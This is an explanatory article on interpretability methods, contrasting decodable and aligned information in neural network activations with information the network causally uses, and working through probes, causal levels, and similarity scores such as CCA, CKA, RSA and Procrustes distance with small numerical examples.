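# Correlation and Causation in Analyses of Neural Network Representations

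## Information a network contains and information it uses

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, so a network can perform a task well while its makers have little idea how. To find out, researchers record the network's internal activity on many inputs and compare the recordings with a property of the input, a second network, activity in a brain, or the network's own output. A close match is a correlation, which does not by itself show that the matching activity helps produce the output.

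### Activations, directions and readouts

A network computes in layers of units. A unit typically multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces one such list per token position. Recording the activations of a layer with *d* units for *n* inputs gives a matrix with *n* rows, one per input, and *d* columns, one per unit.

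Take a toy network that reports how bright a picture is. One of its layers has two units. Unit 1 copies the brightness and unit 2 computes half of it. The output step multiplies unit 1 by one and unit 2 by zero, so the output equals unit 1. Three pictures give this:

| Brightness of picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The two middle columns are the activation matrix, with *n* = 3 and *d* = 2. Each row is also a point on a plane whose axes are the two units. With *d* units, the points lie in a *d*-dimensional activation space.

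A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. The axis of unit 2 is the direction (0, 1), but most directions mix units, as (0.6, 0.8) does. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the activation extends a distance of 2 along that direction. The part of the activation along the direction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to it.

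A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane, which is the whole space in a two-unit layer. In a layer of several thousand units, a subspace of ten directions is only a small part of the space. Projecting an activation onto a subspace keeps the part that lies in the subspace and removes the part at right angles to it.

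A linear readout is a weighted sum of the units, with a constant added if needed. The weights (0, 2) recover brightness from unit 2 alone, and adding a cut-off at 3 makes this readout a classifier that separates the dim picture from the other two. Linear readouts get so much attention because a unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) argue in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that if a linear decoder can extract some information from a pattern of brain activity, a single downstream neuron with enough connections to that pattern could extract it too, though this does not show that any neuron does.

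### Three claims about the same recordings

Someone who has only the table can make several claims about unit 2, and published work often runs them together.

One claim is that brightness is decodable from unit 2, which is true because doubling the unit's value gives the brightness exactly. In a real network, the researcher would train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to find such a readout.

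Another true claim is that unit 2 aligns with the output, or with some other system. The two columns have a correlation of 1, and unit 2 would match a brightness unit in a different network just as closely. Scores such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) extend this comparison to whole layers.

The remaining claim, that the network uses unit 2 to produce its output, is false because the weight on unit 2 is zero. No calculation from the table could have revealed this, because the two unit columns are proportional and any correlation that holds for one holds for the other. More pictures would not help, since both units depend only on brightness. Decodability and alignment can be calculated from recorded numbers, but whether the network uses a unit depends on what would happen to the output if that unit's value were different.

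Activations can also affect a network's output even when probes recover little about that output from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such activations in networks that count objects in images.

### Causal use and the common cause

A network uses the information in a subspace for a behaviour if changing only that information would change the behaviour in the way the information predicts. We can check this directly in the toy network. If we overwrite unit 2 with 3, its value for brightness 6, while the network processes the dimmest picture, the output stays at 2. If we overwrite unit 1 with 6 instead, the output becomes 6.

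The projections of the three pictures' activations onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) are 2, 4 and 6, identical to the outputs, so the direction correlates perfectly with the behaviour. Suppose a researcher takes the activation for the dimmest picture and raises its projection from 2 to 6, leaving the part at right angles unchanged. The activation moves from (2, 1) to (4.4, 4.2), and the output rises to 4.4, short of the 6 expected from the correlation. The effect is smaller because the direction only partly overlaps the axis that the output depends on.

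This is why the definition requires more than just any effect. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. A person can navigate by the map or use it to soak up spilled milk. Both uses have effects, but the street layout on the map affects the result only in navigation. Following the philosopher Rosa Cao, Yetman expects a changed representation to change behaviour in ways that make sense given its content. A researcher who zeroes half a layer and watches the output collapse has shown little more than that the layer affects the output. The condition "only that information" is also hard to meet, since one direction in a real network may carry information about several properties.

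Decodability and alignment can hold without use whenever the causal structure looks like this:

```
            ┌──>  measured subspace
  input  ───┤
            └──>  other activations  ──>  behaviour
```

The input affects both the measured subspace and the behaviour, so the subspace predicts the behaviour even though neither causes the other. Statisticians call a shared influence like this a common cause or confounder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same pattern for refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict refusal accurately, the layer may be producing the refusal, or earlier layers may carry some other concept that affects both. The prediction would be equally accurate in either case.

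A subspace that correlates with behaviour but has no effect on it is epiphenomenal. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses that word for properties that are linearly readable in a model's activations but have no causal connection to its outputs. Unit 2 is epiphenomenal because it lies in the null space of the output weights, the set of directions that those weights map to zero.

### Which study supports which claim

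The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence at one level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to research on network internals, using refusal as their running example.

| Level | Question | Typical methods | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do this layer's activations predict refusal? | Probes, correlations | Refusal is decodable from the layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal |
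| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, activation patching, steering | Intervening here changes refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | For this one prompt, what change would have led to refusal? | An intervention plus a causal model of what stays fixed | This change would have caused refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

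Ablation removes a unit or direction, for example by setting it to zero. Activation patching copies in activations from a run on another input. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the network's behaviour in a particular way. Alignment scores such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measure only association, because they compare recorded activations without changing them.

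Pearl's notation distinguishes precisely between association and intervention. Activations *h* and behaviour *y* are associated when *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*), so that observing *h* changes what one should expect of *y*. The effect of an intervention is described by *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)), the distribution of *y* after an experimenter sets *h* to the value *h′* and lets the rest of the computation run. In the toy network, the output is certain to be 6 when unit 2 is observed at 3, but setting unit 2 to 3 on the dimmest picture leaves the output at 2.

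It is harder to say whether patching can answer counterfactual questions. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its fifth layer had held the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum. They argue that patching alone cannot answer this, because it lacks a model of which background factors stay fixed. That seems too strict for a network without random steps. The prompt and the weights determine everything such a network computes, so rerunning it with the swapped activation gives the answer for that prompt. Their objection is stronger when the question concerns a concept, such as what the model would have output if it had not recognised the tower, because someone must then decide which change to the activations counts as removing the recognition.

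Joshi and colleagues also had language models grade 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5 per cent of the claims with valid scores, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. The share falls to 47 per cent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overstatements. The grading rules treated "encodes" and "represents" as claims at the counterfactual level, but many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", so the figure reflects, to a fair extent, the lack of agreed meanings for these terms.

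### The dispute over "representation"

"Representation" is the most contested word in that vocabulary. On a permissive reading, an activation represents any property it carries information about, meaning that knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. On a stricter reading, the activation must also affect later computation in the network because it carries that information.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) place a third concept, usable information, between the information a network contains and the information it uses. Signals leaving the retina carry the identity of the object in view, but in a tangled format that no simple decoder can exploit. Later visual areas hold the same information in a usable form, which a linear readout can extract. Baker, Lange and colleagues accept that usable information may still go unused and be causally inert.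 They class linear decoding as a test of usability, along with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems through their tables of distances between inputs. To show that the brain uses information, they look to interventions. For example, altering activity in a motion-sensitive area changes a monkey's judgements of which way dots are moving.

Baker and colleagues decline to rank the concepts because one restricted to present use would miss patterns that become useful only later. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound carries a pattern that does not help them understand it until they learn the language. In an informal poll they ran at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their thinking about representation closer to actual use than their published work, and none did the reverse. This fits the view that evidence of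 use is harder to obtain.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a pattern of brain activity represents something only if its function is to convey that information to regions that use it to produce successful behaviour. They write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) reserve the capital letter for information that a system uses, and they support the distinction with an experiment. They used two regression methods to predict one person's responses in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, from a layer of the image-recognition network AlexNet. The two methods predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each regression, the researchers then deleted the 1 per cent of units it weighted most heavily and recorded which of 1,000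 image categories the network got worse at recognising. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149, so fits that were about equally good had given the most weight to units that do different jobs in the network. The test covers one region in one person, and the deletions took place in the network, so it does not show which fit is truer to the brain.

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) argue for a permissive definition, under which an activation represents a signal if a given readout procedure can recover the signal from it, whatever caused the activation. One advantage of this definition is that it covers error and imagination. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake, or dreams of a dog, has brain activity whose content matches nothing in their surroundings. The researchers also added noise to activations of the image network VGG19 until the correlation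 with the original activations fell to about 0.3. Images they reconstructed from the noisy activations in the lower and middle layers still had a correlation above 0.9 with the original images.

What a readout shows depends largely on who or what performs it. In the snake example, the readout is the person's own report, which is already close to a criterion of use. In the VGG19 experiment, it is a computer search for an image whose activations match the noisy ones, and no part of VGG19 performs such a search. The result shows that the layers retain the picture in great detail, but it provides little evidence about what the later layers do with that detail. Researchers can do the experiments without settling the word's meaning, since "decodable" and "causally used" name the two properties.

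### From brain decoding to machine learning

Neuroscientists met the problem first. In 2005 Kamitani, later a co-author of *Readout Representation*, and Frank Tong showed that a linear classifier could tell which way a set of lines was tilted from a brain scan of the person looking at them. Many such studies followed, along with the inference that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false, because a classifier will use any difference in the data, including differences the brain does not use. In one study they cite, classifiers decoded the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but 65 per cent from the area known to specialise in motion. They also argue that showing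 that decoded information predicts behaviour is not enough, because a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses, as in the common-cause diagram.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the mistake to a confusion about who receives the signal. The experimenter can interpret a neuron that fires at every sight of an object. If its firing rate never influences another part of the brain, the rate carries no information for the brain, however well it tracks behaviour. By then Weichwald and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, had already worked out which causal conclusions each combination of experiment and model allows, and had noted that their rules apply to any such model trained on experimental data.

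Machine-learning researchers went through much the same sequence as neuroscientists. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe early studies that found single units responding to recognisable objects, later work showing that such selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance, and probing studies that tempted researchers to infer that a network uses the information a probe can decode from it. A neuroscientist who silences tissue usually disturbs a whole region, but a machine-learning researcher can record every unit in a network and overwrite any of them, and so can usually run the experiment that the definition of causal use requires.

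## How CCA and related scores measure alignment

Units in separately trained networks have no natural pairing. Information that one network carries in a single unit may be spread across fifty units in another, so comparing the networks unit by unit can miss a close correspondence. Alignment scores avoid this problem by comparing whole activation matrices recorded on the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty such measures, which differ mainly in which changes to the activations leave the score the same.

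### Canonical correlation analysis, step by step

For example, two small networks might each have a layer of two units. The units in network X carry two quantities, *a* and *b*, and those in network Y carry the same *a* and a third quantity, *c*. The three quantities vary independently across inputs, with a variance of 100 for *a* and 1 for both *b* and *c*. Recording both layers on the same *n* inputs gives two activation matrices, *X* and *Y*.

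The researcher first centres both matrices, subtracting from each column its own mean, so that only the variation between inputs remains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then searches for one set of weights per network, *w* and *v*, such that the two weighted sums of units correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs:

ρ₁ = the maximum, over all *w* and *v*, of corr(*Xw*, *Yv*)

In the example, the weights (1, 0) pick out *a* in both networks, so ρ₁ = 1. CCA then repeats the search, requiring each network's new weighted sum to be uncorrelated with its earlier one. That leaves only *b* in network X and *c* in network Y, which are unrelated, so ρ₂ = 0. In larger layers, the search continues until there is one canonical correlation for each unit of the smaller layer, in descending order. Most researchers report the mean of these correlations, here (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and some report the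 mean of their squares, also 0.5 here.

In practice a single calculation replaces the search. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set it out in terms of three tables: the covariances among the units of network X (*C*ₓ), those among the units of network Y (*C*ᵧ), and those between the two sets of units (*C*ₓᵧ). The canonical correlations are the singular values of the product

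*C*ₓ^(−1/2) · *C*ₓᵧ · *C*ᵧ^(−1/2)

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes. In the example, the only non-zero entry in *C*ₓᵧ is 100, the covariance between the two copies of *a*. The outer terms each divide it by 10, the standard deviation of *a*, which leaves 1. This division puts every direction on the same scale, so *b* counts for as much as *a* in the mean despite having a hundredth of the variance.

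CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map, meaning any remixing and rescaling of a layer's units that another matrix could undo, because its search for weights absorbs the change. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced CCA as a way to compare deep networks. They wanted this property because the next layer could also undo such a map, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged.

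### Comparing activations with a task or with behaviour

The second matrix can come from another network, but it can also hold task variables, such as the position and speed of an object in a video, or measures of the network's own behaviour. If it has a single column, CCA gives only one canonical correlation and amounts to linear regression. The squared correlation, ρ₁², is then the share of that variable's variance that the best weighted sum of units can explain.

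Raghu and colleagues used CCA in this way on a ResNet, a deep image classifier. They compared its layers with its final scores for five classes: a fire truck and two pairs of similar-looking dog breeds. The layers began to correlate with the fire-truck score earlier in the network than with the dog scores, and the two breeds in each pair had nearly identical correlation curves across the layers. These curves indicate roughly where a class score becomes linearly readable, but not which directions later layers use to compute it.

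A large layer needs only one suitable direction to match a one-column variable perfectly. For example, if network X outputs *b*, its layer still has a canonical correlation of 1 with a task variable equal to *a*.

### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

A plain mean gives every direction equal weight, which is a problem if much of a layer is noise, as evidence suggests it often is. Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they restricted a layer of 512 units to the 25 directions that their method ranked highest, accuracy barely changed, whereas subspaces of randomly chosen units needed far more dimensions to do as well. Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and its final state were still changing well after the network's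 performance had levelled off.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, first keeps only the highest-variance directions in each layer, usually enough to explain 99 per cent of the total variance. It then runs CCA on them and averages the correlations. In the example, *a* accounts for 100/101 of each layer's variance, just over 99 per cent, so SVCCA drops *b* and *c* and returns a score of 1.

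Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*h*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ⟩|

*h*ᵢ is the weighted sum *Xw* from the *i*th round of the search, rescaled to length one, and *x*ⱼ is the column of activations for unit *j*. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the example, the weights are proportional to the standard deviations of *a* and *b*, which are 10 and 1, so the score is 10/11, or about 0.91. The weights come from only one layer, so swapping the layers can change the result.

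Morcos and colleagues used the weighted score to compare networks that had learned real image labels with networks that had memorised randomly shuffled ones. In the later layers, the networks trained on real labels resembled one another more closely than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks differed from one another as much as they differed from the networks trained on real labels.

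Both methods treat variance as a sign of importance. The experiment with 25 directions supports this assumption for the networks that Raghu and colleagues tested, because it measured accuracy after removing the rest of the layer's activity. Calculating either score for a new network does not test whether the assumption holds for that network.

### CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also weight directions by variance, but their method begins with pairs of inputs. The matrix *XX*ᵀ has one row and one column per input, and an entry is large when network X responds to the two inputs with similar activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, multiplies the matching entries of *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, adds the products and divides by a term that makes a perfect match equal to 1. An identity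 in matrix algebra allows the same number to be written in terms of units:

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*. In the example, and leaving out a factor that cancels, *X*ᵀ*Y* has one non-zero entry of 100, while *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* each have the entries 100 and 1 on the diagonal. Linear CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

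Kornblith and colleagues show how CKA differs from CCA. A layer's principal components are uncorrelated directions, ordered by decreasing variance. Both scores can be written as sums of the squared overlaps between every component of one network's layer and every component of the other's. The mean squared canonical correlation weights these overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances. CKA therefore gives the match on *a* a weight of 100 × 100 and the mismatch between *b* and *c* a weight of 1 × 1.

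They give two reasons for preferring such weights. Networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on their largest components, and gradient descent, the procedure used to train them, learns fastest along high-variance directions. They also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights and tested whether each layer was most similar to its counterpart in the other copies. Linear CKA identified the correct layer in 99.3 per cent of cases, PWCCA in 11.1 per cent and mean CCA in 1.4 per cent. The gap was far smaller in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Mean squared CCA scored between 88 and 95 per cent there, depending on where in the layer the recordings came from, and linear CKA between 74 and 96 per cent. This test measures how well a score identifies a layer's position, which need not match the layer's role in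 producing the output. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging scores by whether they respond only to changes that affect behaviour.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed for comparing brains with one another and with models, also compares pairs of inputs. The researcher builds a table *D*ₓ of the distances between every two inputs in network X and a table *D*ᵧ for network Y. Each table has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct entries, and the score is the correlation between the two lists of entries:

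RSA = corr(entries of *D*ₓ, entries of *D*ᵧ)

Researchers using RSA can choose both the distance measure and the type of correlation. If the three quantities in the example are normally distributed and the researcher correlates squared straight-line distances, the RSA score is also about 0.9999.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two clouds of points remain after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. If the layers differ in size, the researcher pads the smaller matrix with columns of zeros. For a rotation *Q*,

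*d*(*X*, *Y*) = the minimum, over all *Q*, of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗

where ‖*M*‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of *M*. Dividing each matrix by its own norm beforehand confines the result to between 0, for a perfect match, and 2. The example gives 2 − 2 × 100/101, or about 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out how close the formula is to that of CKA, which uses the squares of the same singular values. Squaring gives the largest shared directions still more influence.

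The table lists the transformations that leave each score unchanged. "Rotation" includes reflections and any reordering of the units. The last two columns give each score for the example before and after multiplying the activity of *b* in network X by 100.

| Score | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform scaling | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | Example | With *b* × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
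| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions survive the cut | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | No | Yes | No | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| RSA, squared straight-line distances | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | Yes | Only after normalising | No | 0.02 | 1.80 |

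The entries for RSA hold only for this choice of distance. If the researcher instead fills the tables with correlations between activation vectors, as the method's first users did, a rotation can change the score.

### Why CCA fails when inputs are scarce

CCA can undo any linear map, which becomes a problem when there are few inputs. A centred column of *n* numbers has only *n* − 1 free to vary, so once a layer has *n* − 1 units with linearly independent columns, some weighted sum of them reproduces any centred pattern over those inputs, including noise. If both layers have that many such units, every canonical correlation equals 1. With three inputs, two units are enough, so networks X and Y would get a mean CCA of 1 even though *b* and *c* are unrelated. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any score unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value for all full-rank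 layers with at least as many units as inputs.

CCA can overstate alignment even when there are more inputs than units. For example, suppose two layers have 512 units each and are compared on 800 inputs. After centering, the weighted sums available from each layer fill 512 dimensions of a 799-dimensional space, so the two sets must share at least 225 dimensions. At least 225 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, and the mean is at least about 0.44 even if both layers' activations are random.

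The other scores stay informative with fewer inputs, but chance also inflates them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for unrelated activations the expected value of linear CKA grows with the ratio of units to inputs. They also show that the common practice of picking the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper networks, because there are more pairs to pick from. To correct the scores, they shuffle the rows of one matrix many times, which breaks the correspondence between inputs, and recompute the score each time. They then rescale the original score so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1.

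This correction weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the models' linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For a score based on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Raw CKA computed on wide layers with about a thousand inputs may therefore partly measure the width of the layers.

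### Equal scores, unrelated behaviour

Suppose now that there are plenty of inputs and that each network in the example has a single output, a weighted sum of its two units with weights (0, 1). Network X then outputs *b* and network Y outputs *c*, so the behaviour of one doesn't predict the behaviour of the other. Their linear CKA is still 0.9999, because almost all of the variance in each layer comes from *a*, which lies in the null space of the output weights in both networks and so has no effect on the output.

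If we change both sets of output weights to (1, 0), both networks output *a* and so behave identically, but every score in the "Example" column of the table stays the same. Network X outputs *Xu*, where *u* is its output weights. The scores don't change because *u* does not appear in the definition of CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA, CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance, and neither do the weights of any later layer.

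The last column of the table shows the opposite failure. Multiplying the activity of *b* in network X by 100 and dividing its output weight by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but linear CKA drops from 0.9999 to 0.01. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) tried standard scores on function-preserving changes of this kind, and all eight that returned a value showed a difference between the two versions of a network. Armenta adds that plain CCA and PWCCA would have shown no difference. This is wrong for PWCCA, because its weights depend on the scale of the units, and in the example it falls from 0.91 to 0.09.

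Kornblith and colleagues have a reasonable reply to this second failure, which is that training does not set scales at random, and if separately trained networks end up with similar scales, the scales are worth measuring. That reply does not address the output weights, which can differ between two networks whatever the scales are.

The example is deliberately extreme, and a thorough researcher would notice that the networks differ. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer unless the final layer's weights account for the difference, as they do here. Comparing the outputs, *b* with *c*, gives a CKA of 0. In a deep network, scores for every layer would likewise show that the two differ somewhere, but not which part of the earlier activity the later layers had been using.

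### Agreement between possible readouts

The best defence of these scores ties them to what a later layer could extract. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, imagine a target *z*, a list with one number for each input, and ask how well a linear readout could produce it from each network. For network X they choose the readout weights *w* that maximise

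(1/*n*) *z*ᵀ*Xw* − ½ · (a penalty on *w*)

and they do the same for network Y with weights *v*. Multiplying the matching entries of the two readouts, *Xw* and *Yv*, and adding the products measures how far the networks agree about that target. Harvey and colleagues then average this agreement over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and normalise the result.

If the penalty is on the size of the weights, the normalised average equals linear CKA. If it is on the size of the readout's activity, the average equals the mean squared canonical correlation, at least for layers of equal width. Procrustes distance is less closely related to the average. If the distance between suitably normalised activations is small, the best readouts are close on average, but the converse is guaranteed only when the difference between the networks is confined to a few dimensions.

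This is useful because it lets us interpret a geometric score in terms of decodable information. It also explains why rotation does not change the scores, since rotation does not change the difficulty of linear decoding either. But when Harvey and colleagues ask what similar representations imply about similar functions, they answer "Potentially, not very much", and they describe decoding accuracy as a possibly imperfect proxy for function.

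Their result explains the high CKA between networks X and Y. If the target is made of equal parts of *a* and *b*, each scaled to the same variance, the best readout from network X contains them in the ratio 100 to 1, because the penalty discourages large weights. The readout from network Y is also dominated by *a*, so the two readouts agree almost perfectly. The same happens for nearly every random target. If the target is *b* alone, however, it can be read out from network X, but the best readout from network Y is zero. Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the agreement on the least favourable target, which is no higher than zero for this pair. The high average doesn't reveal this disagreement on *b*, which is the only target that matters if network X outputs *b*.

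Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer a related defence. They scored pairs of layers by the share of one layer's variance explained by a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Among simple fully connected image classifiers, CKA and RSA tracked this measure closely (*R*² of 0.94 and 0.91), and SVCCA less so (0.65). They also prove that if each of two layers can be perfectly reconstructed from the other, both hold the same information about every task that depends only on the input, so ideal output stages would do equally well on either. The proof requires perfect reconstruction; in the example, linear regression on either layer explains 99 per cent of the other's variance, but network Y is still no use for a task that depends on *b*.

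Both defences concern readouts that someone could build, whereas a trained network has one particular set of weights. Choosing a better target reduces the difference between such a readout and the network's own weights, but doesn't eliminate it. In the brightness network of the previous section, unit 1 carries the brightness and unit 2 carries half of it. If the target is the network's own output, the readout that corresponds to CKA therefore weights the two units in the ratio two to one, but the network itself gives unit 2 a weight of zero.

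## What probing accuracy measures

A probe is another readout that a researcher builds, but it predicts a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, rather than another network's activity. Its accuracy depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the network, although it looks easier to interpret than a CKA score.

### From a frozen network to a score

In a probing study, the researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs it on a set of inputs, and records the activations of one layer. Each activation *h* gets a label *z* for the property of interest, usually from human annotators. The researcher then trains a probe on part of the data to predict *z* from *h* and measures its accuracy on the rest.

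Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, followed this procedure with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection in which linguists have marked every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their linear probe computes one weighted sum of the units per tag, and a function called softmax turns the 45 sums into probabilities:

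*q*(*z* | *h*) = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

Training on 39,832 sentences adjusted only *A* and *b*. On held-out sentences, the probe chose the right tag for 97.2 per cent of words.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recommends comparing it with lower and upper bounds, such as a classifier that always guesses the most common label, a probe on a network with random weights, and a model trained directly on the labels. When Hewitt and Liang probed a version of ELMo whose context-mixing layers still had random weights, the linear probe reached 96.3 per cent. Training those layers therefore added less than one percentage point to the probe's accuracy.

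### When the probe does the learning

A probe with enough capacity can learn to assign the labels itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the activation for "walk" to the tag "verb". The probe can do this by recognising the word, without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang measure this capacity with a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabel the corpus accordingly, so if "walk" gets the tag "adverb", it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

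| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The probe's high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

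Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that this raises the probe's accuracy there.

Other researchers have objected to control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table, and ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising when knowing a language involves so much memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Its probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech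 tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's criterion, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

This second objection seems right. A random tag depends only on the word, so the control task is easier on layers from which the word is easy to read. Hewitt and Liang's own figures fit this, since the same linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on random tags from ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent from its second. Low selectivity can therefore result from the layer as well as the probe.

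### Correlated properties

A selective probe may still rely on a feature that only correlates with the label. Hewitt and Liang found that their hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had marked a singular one. They suspect that the probe combined one cue for plural endings with another for names. If so, the probe could score well on plural names even if ELMo did not represent plural proper nouns as a category.

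*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to a confounder of this kind. Its probes take activations from the written-out reasoning of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and predict whether patching with each one will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activation and label.

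All 50 probes at the main layers beat their shuffled controls. The average gap in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The probes therefore detect something besides position, though the shuffled controls cannot rule out other properties that differ between successes and failures at the same position.

### Information and ease of extraction

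Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing an activation *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

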